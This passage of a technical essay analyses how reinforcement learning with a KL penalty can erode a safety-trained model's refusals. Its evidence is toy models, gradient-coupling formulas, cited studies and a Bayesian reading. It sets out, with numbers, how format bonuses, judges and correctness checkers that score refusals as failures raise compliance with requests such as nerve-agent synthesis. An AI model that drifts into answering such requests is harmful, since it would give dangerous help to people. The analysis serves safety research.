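One response is to stop relying on averages. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) tries this with costs, which are scores for how harmful an answer is. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, keeps the average cost under a limit, while the newer variants give extra weight to the worst part of the cost distribution. On HarmBench, a benchmark of adversarial harmful requests not used in training or model selection, a GPT-4o-mini judge comparing pairs of answers tended to rate the newer variants' answers as less harmful. This is only indirect evidence about KL penalties, since the method changes how training treats costs, not how it averages divergence over prompts. It suggests that giving more weight to rare bad outcomes in training can also help on prompts outside the training set.

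### Rewards that distinguish refusals from answers

The second premise of the retention argument is that the reward is flat on harmful prompts. Small features of the reward can break flatness, even with a checker that compares the final number with 84 and seems unable to score one answer about nerve agents higher than another. In all of the following cases, the harmful prompt is in the training set, the penalty is fully active, and the policy reaches the exact optimum.

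Some training setups give a bonus for format, such as putting the final result in a box. Kini and colleagues list format among the typical rewards for reasoning models, alongside correctness and verifier scores. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 and applies to every prompt. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" has no result to put in a box, but a numbered recipe could easily end with one. If all compliant answers get the bonus and no refusals do, the odds of compliance at the optimum rise by a factor of $e^{0.1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of compliance rises from 1 percent to 2.7 percent, which a safety test might miss. With $\beta = 0.01$, it rises from 1 percent to 99.6 percent.

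The same bonus does no harm if refusals and compliant answers follow the format equally often. The optimum then contains more boxed refusals and more boxed recipes, but the ratio of refusals to recipes stays the same. The reward isn't flat, but its covariance with safety, which determines the drift, is zero. A developer who wants a format reward can therefore limit the damage by first teaching the model to refuse in the required format.

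A judge model is a greater risk than a format check because it grades the whole answer. Suppose a judge grades answers to general conversation prompts from 0 to 1, and gives a polite refusal 0.3 and a detailed, compliant answer 0.5. If the model initially complies 1 percent of the time, the optimal policy complies about 7 percent of the time with beta at 0.1, and about 36 percent with beta at 0.05. A judge that favored refusals by the same margin would make the model safer, reducing compliance to 0.14 percent with beta at 0.1. Casper and colleagues point out that human graders can lean this way too, and may end up preferring evasive or empty answers when they have to select text that satisfies certain constraints.

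The largest effect comes from a prompt that is both a capability task and a harmful request. Suppose a set of chemistry questions includes one whose correct answer is a step in making a toxic agent, and the checker gives 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else, including a refusal. The reference refuses 99 percent of the time and answers correctly the other 1 percent. With beta at 0.1, the weight of a correct answer grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the optimal policy refuses

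$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.01 \times e^{10}} \approx 0.0045$$

of the time, or less than half a percent. Even if half of the reference's compliant answers were wrong, the optimal policy would still refuse less than 1 percent of the time. The penalty is working as designed here. Always answering correctly has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference and so a penalty of 0.46, and the reward for it is 1.

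Even if stronger safety training made the reference comply only once in ten thousand times, always correctly, the optimal policy would refuse only 31 percent of the time. A larger beta would preserve more refusals but also limit learning. Keeping refusals at 98 percent for the original reference would take a beta of about 1.4. At that beta, the optimal policy would solve a mathematics problem that the reference solves 20 percent of the time only 34 percent of the time.

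Actual training may preserve more refusals on such a question than the optimum would. The policy learns from answers that it samples, so it can't be rewarded for a correct answer it never gives. If it refuses 99 percent of the time and training draws 16 samples per prompt, about 15 percent of the batches containing the prompt include a compliant answer. If only one answer in ten thousand complies, that falls to 0.16 percent, and a short run might never sample one. Premise 4, that training reaches the optimum, then fails in a way that favors safety. This protection is fragile, because the first rewarded answer makes the next one more likely, and anything that raises compliance through other prompts will speed this up.

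Real checkers score refusals as failures. In the web search tasks of *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a program looks for a line in the final message that begins with "The answer is:" and gives zero if it can't extract an answer, so a refusal without that line gets the same reward as a failed search. In the competitive programming tasks, a program gives 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. This is reasonable for a question about sports history or a sorting exercise, but if the model ought to decline some of the questions, the reward teaches it to answer them.

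### What published training mixtures contain

The retention argument applies when training includes harmful prompts and the reward is the same for every answer to them. But in most published descriptions of capability training, harmful prompts are either missing, as in the runs of Cho and colleagues, or present in tasks meant to train safety, where the reward presumably favors safe answers.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, is nearer to the first pattern. It describes post-training data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation. A separate series, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model in mathematics, code, precise instruction following and a general mix. Neither list includes safety. General conversation data can contain harmful requests, but the reward on them would be flat only if refusing and complying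 received exactly the same score. The RL-Zero models also start without safety training, so they have no refusals to preserve.

NVIDIA's recent models follow the second pattern. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists 21 training environments (sets of tasks with a means of scoring them), including safety, mathematics, code, chat and puzzles. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* also has a safety environment. If harmful prompts made up 4 percent of such a mixture, losing 5 nats on each would add 0.2 to the average KL, forty times as much as in the earlier example. But if the safety environment rewards refusals, the reward preserves them more than the KL penalty does, and training would still favor refusal even if beta were zero.

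A harmful prompt is unlikely to get a flat reward by accident, since a mathematics checker needs a correct result to compare with, and a request for a weapon has none. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes sending answers from each environment to that environment's own verifier or reward model. A harmful request in a safety environment therefore goes to a safety scorer, while a dangerous question that ended up in a science environment would go to the science verifier, as in the chemistry case. For a harmful prompt to earn a constant reward, someone would have to add it to training specifically so that only the penalty acts on it.

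Developers also deliberately remove flat prompts, because the policy learns nothing about the task from a prompt on which all answers earn the same reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* keeps a web search question only if a strong model solves it clearly more often than a weak one does, or if the weak model never solves it. The stated purpose is to ensure that every question contains some reward signal. Before reinforcement learning begins, *Nemotron 3 Super* filters out prompts that the model already answers correctly every time. This saves computing time, but it also removes the KL penalty from those prompts.

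Behavior that training leaves out may change anyway. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that training on all environments at once gave stable gains, while training on a single environment led to severe regressions on other benchmarks. The safety environment presumably goes through the same filter as the others. If so, the filter drops the harmful requests that the model already refuses every time, and neither the reward nor the penalty then protects those refusals directly.

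## How an update on one prompt changes the answers to another

Premise 4 of the retention argument is that training reaches the optimum for each prompt separately. This suits a tabular policy but may not hold for a language model, which uses the same weights for every prompt. So a training step that makes the right answer to an algebra problem more likely also changes the probabilities of the answers to a request for nerve-agent instructions. For a single small step, calculus gives the size and direction of that change.

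### The effect of one training step

Take a harmful prompt $x'$ that doesn't occur in training, and one possible answer to it, $y'$, such as a recipe. Each training step moves the weights along the gradient of the objective, which is a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how fast the objective rises as that weight increases. The learning rate $\eta$, a small number, sets the length of the step:

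$$\Delta\theta = \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

An answer's score is its reward minus beta times the log ratio of the policy's probability for that answer to the reference's. The advantage $A(x,y)$ is how much higher the answer $y$ scores than the policy's answers to the same prompt $x$ score on average.

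When the weights change a little, any quantity that depends on them changes by approximately the inner product of its own gradient with the step. For the log-probability of the recipe, this gives

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\Big[A(x,y)\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big\rangle\Big].$$

The inner product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results, which gives the coupling between the two answers. A step that makes the algebra answer more likely makes the recipe more likely if the coupling is positive, and less likely if it is negative. For a tabular policy, the coupling between different prompts is always zero because their gradients involve different parameters. The formula doesn't include the harmful prompt's reward or KL divergence, because neither is in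 the objective.

The KL penalty enters only through the advantage. At the first step the policy equals the reference, so the log ratio is zero for every answer and the penalty has no effect, whatever the value of beta. The first step therefore changes the answers to harmful prompts as much as it would without a penalty. Later, the penalty lowers the advantage of training answers that have become more likely than under the reference, which slows further movement.

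Coupling is easiest to see in one layer of the network, where a matrix of weights multiplies the activations, the numbers that the layer receives as input. If each answer has a single token, the inner product of the two gradients for that matrix is a product of two similarities. The first is between the activations that the two prompts produce, and the second is between the changes in the layer's output that would favor each answer. An algebra problem and a harmful request couple strongly if they produce similar activations and if the same change in the layer's output favors both solving the problem and complying with the request.

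Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the corresponding formula for supervised training and splits it into three factors. The first is the gap between the network's prediction and the target, the second is the similarity between the two inputs, computed from inner products of gradients, and the third keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. The formula omits terms that grow with the square of the learning rate. Ren argues that these are small over one step or a short stretch of training but grants that they can matter in the long run. Over thousands of steps, the coupling can change as the weights do, so a single calculation at the start won't predict the final policy.

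*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) applied this analysis to language models and proposed it as an explanation for a type of hallucination in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same decomposition to study over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. It analyzes only the first token of the answer, because the input for each later token also includes the answer tokens before it. This restriction matters less for refusals than it would for mathematical proofs, because the opening words usually show whether the model is refusing.

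The one-step influence of one example on another is also symmetric, as *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves in a study of models that process images as well as text. In the formula above, the symmetry holds because an inner product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. If a push toward the correct algebra answer makes the recipe more likely, an equal push toward the recipe makes the algebra answer more likely by the same amount. Safety training and capability training can therefore each disturb behavior learned from the other.

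### A model with two prompts

A model with one adjustable weight, $\theta$, and two prompts is enough to show how premise 4 fails. The first prompt tests a capability and has one correct and one incorrect answer. The log-odds of the correct answer equal $\theta$, which starts at 0, so the policy is correct half the time at first. The second prompt is harmful and never appears in training. The reference refuses it 99 percent of the time, so the log-odds of refusal are 4.6. Each unit increase in $\theta$ lowers these log-odds by the overlap $\rho$, which represents the coupling between answering correctly and complying.

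The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and beta is 0.1. By the closed formula for the optimum, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of $e^{1/0.1} = e^{10}$, so the optimum for the capability prompt is $\theta = 10$. The log-odds of refusal on the harmful prompt then fall by $10\rho$.

| Overlap $\rho$ | Refusals at the optimum | KL on the capability prompt | KL on the harmful prompt |
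|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 99.9% | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 99% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 93% | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.69 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.69 | 4.6 |

In every row, the policy is exactly at its optimum on the capability prompt, with the same KL divergence from the reference. At an overlap of 0.5, the policy has moved three times as far on a prompt it never trained on. With a negative overlap, the same training makes the model slightly safer.

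The coupling formula gives the first step. At $\theta = 0$, the advantage and slope are both 0.5 for a correct answer and both −0.5 for an incorrect one, so their product averages 0.25. With a learning rate of 1 and an overlap of 0.5, the log-probability of complying rises by about 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.12, which takes compliance from 1 percent to 1.13 percent. The log-probability of refusing falls by only 0.00125. A test that counts refusals on a few hundred prompts wouldn't detect the change, even though compliance has become about 13 percent more frequent.

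The next table follows the rest of the run, again with an overlap of 0.5.

| $\theta$ | Correct | KL on the capability prompt | Refusals | KL on the harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.33 | 97% | 0.01 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.60 | 93% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.68 | 83% | 0.33 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.69 | 64% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.69 | 40% | 2.1 |

Most of the refusals disappear after the policy has almost finished learning. Between $\theta = 4$ and $\theta = 10$, accuracy rises by less than two percentage points and the KL on the capability prompt by 0.09 nats, while refusals fall from 93 to 40 percent. The KL on the capability prompt can't exceed 0.69 nats, because the reference already gave the correct answer half the time. The KL on the harmful prompt can grow much larger, because the reference complied with a probability of only 0.01.

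A short run would stop before the worst of this. At $\theta = 6$ the gradient is about 250 times smaller than at the start, so the last part of the change in $\theta$ takes a very large number of steps. Real training is less protected in this way because it includes problems the model hasn't yet solved. These keep producing large updates after the easy problems have stopped, and if their overlap with compliance has the same sign, the shifts add up.

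### A safe solution that training does not find

One might blame the loss of refusals on a lack of capacity, since a model with a single weight can't raise one set of log-odds without moving the other. Adding a second weight removes that excuse. Let the log-odds of a correct answer still equal $\theta_1$, and let the log-odds of complying with the harmful request be

$$-4.6 + 0.5\,\theta_1 + 0.87\,\theta_2.$$

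Setting $\theta_1 = 10$ and $\theta_2 = -5.8$ now solves the capability prompt as well as before, and the two contributions to compliance cancel, so the model still refuses 99 percent of the time. But gradient ascent from the reference doesn't reach this solution. The objective contains only the capability prompt, whose answers don't depend on $\theta_2$, so the slope for $\theta_2$ is zero at every step and $\theta_2$ never changes. Training ends at $\theta_1 = 10$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, with 40 percent refusals, as in the smaller model.

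The objective has the same value for every pair with $\theta_1 = 10$, and these pairs are the tied optima that exist when training includes no harmful prompts. Raising beta doesn't break the tie, because the penalty also depends only on $\theta_1$. Gradient ascent converges to the optimum closest to its starting point, but closeness in the weights doesn't guarantee similar behavior on a prompt that the objective omits.

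Large networks also appear to have room for safe solutions. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, looked for them during supervised fine-tuning. They ran harmful prompts through a safety-trained model and recorded the activations $X$ entering a weight matrix in each layer. Then they restricted every update $\Delta W$ to directions in which those activations hardly vary, so that $\Delta W X \approx 0$ and the matrix's output on the harmful prompts barely changes. On four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, their full method gave the lowest harmfulness scores among the defenses they compared, with little loss of accuracy on the tasks.

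The result supports the distinction between what a network could do and what ordinary training finds, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the projection, because the full method also penalizes changes in internal features linked to refusal, measured on harmful prompts. Peng and colleagues defend the combination by arguing that activations can shift even if weights barely change. But for a fixed prompt, activations in one layer can shift only if weights in earlier layers have changed, so the argument applies to methods that protect just some of the weights. Their projection protects only the output matrix of each layer's feed-forward block, so changes in other weights can still shift the activations that the added penalty covers.

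### How a penalty on training prompts can limit drift elsewhere

Coupling also lets the KL penalty protect prompts that it doesn't cover, because limiting the change in a shared weight limits the change in the answers to other prompts that use it. In the model with one weight, a penalty on the capability prompt alone puts the optimum at $\theta = 1/\beta$, so the log-odds of refusing the harmful prompt fall by $\rho/\beta$. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 moves the optimum from 10 to 2. With an overlap of 0.5, the model then refuses the harmful prompt 97 percent of the time instead of 40, but its accuracy on the capability prompt is 88 percent instead of nearly 100.

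Harmless prompts can also help preserve refusals, even when all their answers earn the same reward. Suppose that half of the training prompts are now copies of a chat prompt with two equally likely answers that earn the same reward, and that each unit of $\theta$ raises the log-odds of one of them by 0.5. Any change on this prompt increases the penalty without increasing the reward, so with beta at 0.1 the joint optimum falls from $\theta = 10$ to about 4. Although neither training prompt is harmful, the model ends up refusing the harmful prompt 93 percent of the time instead of 40, and accuracy is less than two points lower.

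With the second weight, the outcome depends on how the chat prompt uses it. If the chat prompt's log-odds have slopes of 0.5 and 0.87 in the two weights, the same as compliance, the only way to solve the capability prompt without disturbing the chat prompt is to set $\theta_2 = -5.8$, which also leaves the harmful prompt unchanged. If the chat prompt's slopes are instead 0.5 and −0.87, the unique optimum has $\theta_2 = +5.8$. The effects of the two weights then cancel on the chat prompt but add on the harmful one, and refusals fall below half a percent. Keeping a model near its reference on harmless conversation can therefore protect refusals or make their loss worse, depending on which weights the prompts share.

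In a study of real models, the KL penalty had a net protective effect. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter chat models on mathematics and programming examples, with and without a KL penalty toward the starting model. They then tested refusals, truthfulness, deference to users' opinions and a dozen other behaviors. The scores moved by an average of 4.68 percentage points without a penalty, 4.26 with beta at 0.05, 3.80 at 0.1 and 2.29 at 0.5. Of 112 scores, 32 had clearly shifted without a penalty and 13 with the strongest.

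The penalty applied only to the mathematics and programming prompts, and the objective contained no target for the tested behaviors, so the gain must have come through shared weights. As in the model with one weight, a stronger penalty may protect other behaviors partly by slowing all learning. The penalty also reduced some improvements, because it opposes change in any direction. This was supervised fine-tuning, where the main loss is measured in nats rather than units of reward, so a beta of 0.5 there isn't equivalent to a beta of 0.5 in reinforcement learning.

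### Supervised targets and sampled answers

Fine-tuning on written examples tends to disturb other behavior more than reinforcement learning does, and part of the reason appears to be that its updates are larger. Suppose the policy gives a correct answer 1 percent of the time. A supervised step on that answer raises its log-odds at a rate of 0.99. An average reinforcement learning step raises them at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99, a hundredth of that, because the policy rarely samples the answer. Once the policy gives the correct answer half the time, the supervised update is only twice as large.

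Supervised training should do more damage than reinforcement learning for the same gain in accuracy because a written solution also fixes the wording, length and layout. A larger push alone doesn't explain the difference. In the model with two prompts, a push a hundred times larger teaches the task a hundred times faster and disturbs the harmful prompt a hundred times more, so the damage for a given gain stays the same. Take a target solution of 300 tokens to which the reference gives an average probability of 0.8 per token, as a geometric mean. A policy that learned to reproduce it word for word would lie 67 nats from the reference. Reinforcement learning accepts any correct answer, so a policy that started at 50 percent accuracy and became always correct could lie as little as 0.69 nats away. The supervised model has to make many changes unrelated to correctness, and each of them can spill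 over to other prompts.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found evidence of this in harmless data. They fine-tuned models on parts of Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions with written answers, using either the fifth of the examples with the longest gradients or a fifth with gradients near the median length. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 18.4 percent of harmful requests after training on the long-gradient examples and 5.8 percent after training on the median ones. The long-gradient examples were typically short-answer tasks, such as classification, where the target answer was terser than the model's own style. Gradient clipping, which caps the length of each step, did not solve the problem, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

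Three comparisons found that supervised fine-tuning changes a model more than reinforcement learning does. *SRFT* (2025) represents each model as a point computed from its output probabilities and finds that supervised fine-tuning moves the model further from the base model than reinforcement learning does. The supervised model also performed better, so some of the extra distance may reflect more learning. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this weakness by comparing two versions of Qwen3-14B that did about equally well at mathematics. Supervised training had turned and rescaled the strongest directions of the weight matrices much more than reinforcement learning had. Elcock and colleagues tested several behaviors in four models and found an average shift of 4.96 points after supervised training and 1.53 after RLVR.

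### Evidence from gradients, activations and weights

A direct test of the coupling formula would compare the gradients from rewarded mathematics answers with the gradients of refusals. Bach and colleagues ran a similar test on supervised data. They subtracted the weights of the safety-trained model from those of the pretrained model it came from, which gives the direction that would undo the safety training, and compared this direction with the gradients of harmless examples. Over all the weights, the cosine similarity (the inner product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths) was close to zero, which is normal in so many dimensions. Two random directions among 8 billion weights typically have a cosine of about 1/90,000.

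Coupling with a tiny cosine can still do harm, because long gradients and thousands of steps with the same sign can make it matter. Bach and colleagues therefore looked only at the 1,000 weights, within each part of the network, that safety training had changed most. For one matrix in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine was 0.276 for examples with long gradients and 0.244 for those with moderate ones. The differences were smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, and there were none in the middle layers of either model. Training steps go against the gradient of a loss, so a positive cosine with the loss gradient would mean movement away from the pretrained weights. The comparison must therefore have used the direction of the update for these numbers to support the idea that the examples undo safety training.

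Elcock and colleagues measured activations instead of gradients. For refusal, they averaged the activations at the last input token for two contrasting sets of prompts and took the difference between the averages, often called the refusal direction. They then measured the distance between the averages after training, as a share of the original distance. Supervised training shrank this distance, while RLVR left it mostly unchanged. Across the trained checkpoints, changes in the distance correlated with changes in refusal behavior at 0.81 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.92).

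A correlation can't show that the smaller distance caused the model to refuse less, and a few dozen checkpoints from four models aren't independent cases. Still, the result fits the coupling account. Training on mathematics examples changed an internal feature that the model uses to tell which requests it should refuse. In the supervised runs, some behaviors also worsened early and partly recovered later, while activations kept moving away from the starting point. Elcock and colleagues suggest that early updates interfere broadly with shared weights and later ones become more specific to the task.

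Zhu and colleagues compared published models with the ones from which training had started to see what reinforcement learning does to the weights. Supervised training left between 0.6 and 18.8 percent of the weights with the same stored values, while reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent. Much of this apparent lack of change comes from rounding, because the usual storage format can't record very small changes, and most of it disappeared when they raised the learning rate. In five runs from the same starting model, on different data and with different algorithms, the sets of changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. When Zhu and colleagues scrambled the weights of particular layers without altering the model's output, the overlap in those layers fell to chance.

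So the starting model largely determines where the updates land, whatever the training data. To explain this, Zhu and colleagues begin with a limit on each step. If a step changes the policy by a KL divergence of at most $K$, then for small $K$ the change in the weights satisfies

$$\|\Delta\theta\| \le \sqrt{2K/\mu},$$

approximately, where $\mu$ is the least sensitivity of the policy's answers to the weights along the directions that the step uses. They show that such a limit exists even without a KL penalty, because standard algorithms clip how much an answer's probability can change in one update. Within the limit, they argue, the shape of the pretrained network steers the step toward directions to which its answers are less sensitive. Their conclusion is that this "avoids dramatic changes in model behavior".

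The limit gives weak protection on prompts outside training. To first order, one step can change the log-probability of a refusal by at most the length of that log-probability's gradient times the length of the step. Suppose the gradient has length 1, $\mu$ is 1 and $K$ is 0.0001 nats. One step can then change the log-probability by up to 0.014, and a thousand steps in the same direction by up to 14. A drop of 4.6 in the log-odds of refusal is enough to take the refusal rate from 99 percent to 50 percent. The limit is also measured at each step from the current policy, not from the safety-trained reference.

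A second problem is that, in training, the sensitivity $\mu$ describes only the answers to the training prompts. A direction with little effect on algebra can have a large effect on refusals, as $\theta_2$ did in the example with two weights. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) summarizes this theory and notes that the KL limit constrains "the size of the update, but not its location".

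It is unclear whether the location of reinforcement learning's updates helps preserve refusals. *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which safety training changed the weights very little, mostly by adding output directions that the original matrices hardly used. A network's strongest directions may therefore have little to do with refusals. Zhu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning mostly spares those directions, and its updates could fall among the weaker ones where safety training made its small changes. They analyzed weights and did not test this possibility.

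Das and colleagues ranked directions in the weights by how sharply the loss on the training task responds to them. They report that even small components of an update along the most sensitive directions significantly reduced correct refusals. They call these directions critical for alignment, although they selected them with the task loss. If the result holds, some of the weights most important for the task are also important for refusing. Under the coupling formula, drift requires this kind of overlap.

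## What it means to read the KL penalty as Bayesian inference

Training on mathematics can change a model's refusals because both depend on the same weights. Whether such a change is a mistake depends on what training is supposed to compute. According to Korbak and colleagues, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty computes an approximate Bayesian update. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possibilities. It multiplies the probability of each possibility by a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, and rescales the products to add up to 1. The result is the posterior. In this reading, the reference is the prior, the reward supplies the likelihood, and the optimal policy is the posterior.

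### Reward as evidence

A reward is a score, not an observation, so Korbak and colleagues introduce an imaginary event to observe, called optimality. Its probability given an answer $y$ is $e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so every reward has to be zero or negative. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward ensures this without changing the optimum. For example, subtracting 1 turns a checker's rewards of 1 and 0 into 0 and −1, so the likelihood is 1 for a correct answer and $e^{-1/\beta}$ for an incorrect one.

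In the earlier example with three answers, the reference gives the correct answer B a probability of 0.2, and beta is 0.5. The likelihood of a wrong answer is $e^{-2}$, about 0.135, and Bayes's rule gives

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.135} = 0.65,$$

the same as the closed formula. Rejection sampling keeps wrong answers with this same probability of 0.135, so it amounts to applying Bayes's rule by throwing samples away.

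Beta sets the strength of the evidence. A correct answer is $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as an incorrect one to count as optimal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that removing the penalty makes the update infinitely strong, as if the observation were absolute truth. The very small coefficients Cho and colleagues used are close to that extreme.

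Nobody can list all possible answers to compute the posterior, so training approximates it. Variational inference, a standard statistical method, searches a family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. Here the family contains every distribution that the network can represent, and training raises the right-hand side of

$$\log p(\text{optimal}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

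The left-hand side is the log probability that an answer drawn from the reference counts as optimal. The right-hand side, which statisticians call the evidence lower bound, is the training objective for one prompt divided by beta. The rearrangement that gave the optimum also shows that the two sides differ by the KL divergence of the policy from the posterior. In the example, the left-hand side is −1.18 and the right-hand side is −1.6 for a policy that stays at the reference, so the KL divergence of the reference from the posterior is 0.42 nats.

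Korbak and colleagues prefer this reading because it explains why the penalty belongs in the objective. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, however good the reward is, and the model loses its variety. They add that some methods outside reinforcement learning that minimize a divergence from a target work about as well, and conclude that the divergence explains why both approaches succeed. That conclusion is harder to defend now that many developers train reasoning models without any penalty. The argument is also about fluency and variety, so it has no direct bearing on refusals.

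### Choosing a target and approximating it

The Bayesian reading separates choosing a target distribution from producing answers from it, two tasks that reinforcement learning combines. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The developer first chooses a target that gives zero probability to every text containing a curse and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts the same. The developer can then reach that target either by training the weights or by discarding texts with curses.

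Training can therefore go wrong because the target is bad or because the model fails to match a good target. In the chemistry example, the checker rewards a step in making a toxic agent, so the target is bad, and a better optimizer would produce more harmful answers. If a model stops refusing after training on algebra alone, the target may have been fine.

Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary. It doesn't explain why reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence during training, and it gives little guidance on settings such as beta. They also take the reward as given, although a reward model is a proxy for people's preferences and the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) adds that researchers poorly understand how methods of approximating a target differ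 in their biases. Those biases matter for harmful prompts outside training, because the objective doesn't favor any answer to them over another.

The original argument treats the model as one distribution over whole texts, with no prompts. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) writes out the version that developers use, which averages over a distribution of prompts and gives each prompt its own prior. To work out what evidence on one prompt implies for another, we also need a joint prior, which assigns probabilities to combinations of answers to different prompts. The objective is compatible with more than one joint prior.

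### Independent prompts and a shared cause

The simplest joint prior treats the prompts as independent, so the answer to one carries no information about the answer to another. Evidence about algebra then changes only the algebra answers, and a harmful prompt without evidence keeps its prior. The retention argument has the same conclusion but requires harmful prompts in the objective. Bayes's rule removes that requirement because it gives a posterior for every prompt, including those outside training. But training follows the objective, so the policy may not match this posterior on prompts the objective omits.

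The usual penalty fits the independent model because the KL divergence between two sets of independent distributions is the sum of the divergences for the separate prompts, and training also sums the penalty over prompts.

Taken literally, however, independence between prompts rules out any generalization. After training on the 7,500 problems of MATH, the posterior for a new problem would still be the reference. Developers train on those problems to improve the model on others, so they must believe that prompts have something in common.

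Hubinger and colleagues treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of the world. Text is like the output of a camera, and the model has to infer the hidden states of the world behind it. Conditioning on an observation changes the probabilities of those hidden states, and through them the probabilities of other observations. For example, if we learn that we will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we should conclude that it is already there today. They count fine-tuning with a KL penalty, like prompting, as a way of conditioning a model.

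For a chat model, the hidden state could be the kind of assistant that is writing the answers. Suppose there are two candidates. A cautious assistant refuses 99 percent of harmful requests and has a prior probability of 0.9. An assistant that answers everything refuses only 5 percent and has a prior probability of 0.1. The predicted refusal rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.896,$$

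or about 90 percent. Now suppose the model solves a chemistry exercise that the cautious assistant would solve 10 percent of the time, because it usually declines chemistry questions, and the other assistant 90 percent of the time. The evidence favors the permissive assistant 9 to 1. That exactly cancels the prior odds of 9 to 1 for the cautious one, so each now has a probability of 0.5, and the predicted refusal rate is

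$$0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.52.$$

Given the assumptions, the correct Bayesian update lowers the refusal rate from 90 to 52 percent, even though the evidence came from a chemistry exercise and no harmful prompt earned any reward.

A larger beta weakens the update. With a positive beta, the likelihood of optimality for an assistant is its success rate plus $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its failure rate, so failures also add to the likelihood, but less than successes do.

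| Beta | Evidence for the permissive assistant | Predicted refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 9 to 1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 4.1 to 1 | 69% |
| 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 81% |

Many weak pieces of evidence can have a larger effect than one strong piece. If the permissive assistant had only a 0.1 percent advantage on each of 7,500 problems, and each problem counted as separate evidence, the combined evidence would favor it about 1,800 to 1, and predicted refusals would fall to about 5 percent. If both assistants solved the problems equally often, predicted refusals would stay at 90 percent. Evidence of 9 to 1 for the cautious assistant would raise them to 98 percent.

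A developer can't tell from the reference's refusal rate how much such evidence would change that rate. If the reference were certainly a single assistant that refuses 89.6 percent of harmful requests whatever else it does, it would have the same refusal rate as the mixture above, but no chemistry exercise would change it. The developer could test this by placing answers to borderline chemistry questions earlier in a conversation and checking whether the frozen reference then refuses less.

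### Drift as an error or as a reasonable update

Whether drift counts as an error depends on the joint prior one accepts. If prompts are independent, any drift on a harmful prompt that carries no reward is a failure to match the target. Korbak's thesis loosely supports this view. He argues that nobody can be certain of having the right reward, so staying close to a prior learned from human writing is a useful constraint on a capable model. He also describes alignment as a series of updates, where the posterior from one stage of training becomes the prior for the next. If prompts are independent, the evidence from successive stages multiplies, so nothing learned about algebra can cancel what safety training established about nerve agents.

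The main objection is that, under the independent model, every improvement on a new algebra problem would also count as an error. To count lost refusals as errors but not better algebra, we have to assume that algebra problems share a cause with each other but not with harmful requests. This may be true, but the KL penalty doesn't establish it.

Successive updates can also count the same evidence more than once. The variant of *DeepSeekMath* that replaces the reference with the current policy does this because it applies the same reward again each round. In the example with three answers, three rounds at a beta of 0.5 would raise the probability of the correct answer to 99 percent instead of 65, if each round reached its optimum. With shared weights, the new prior also contains any drift from earlier rounds, so the penalty then protects the drifted behavior.

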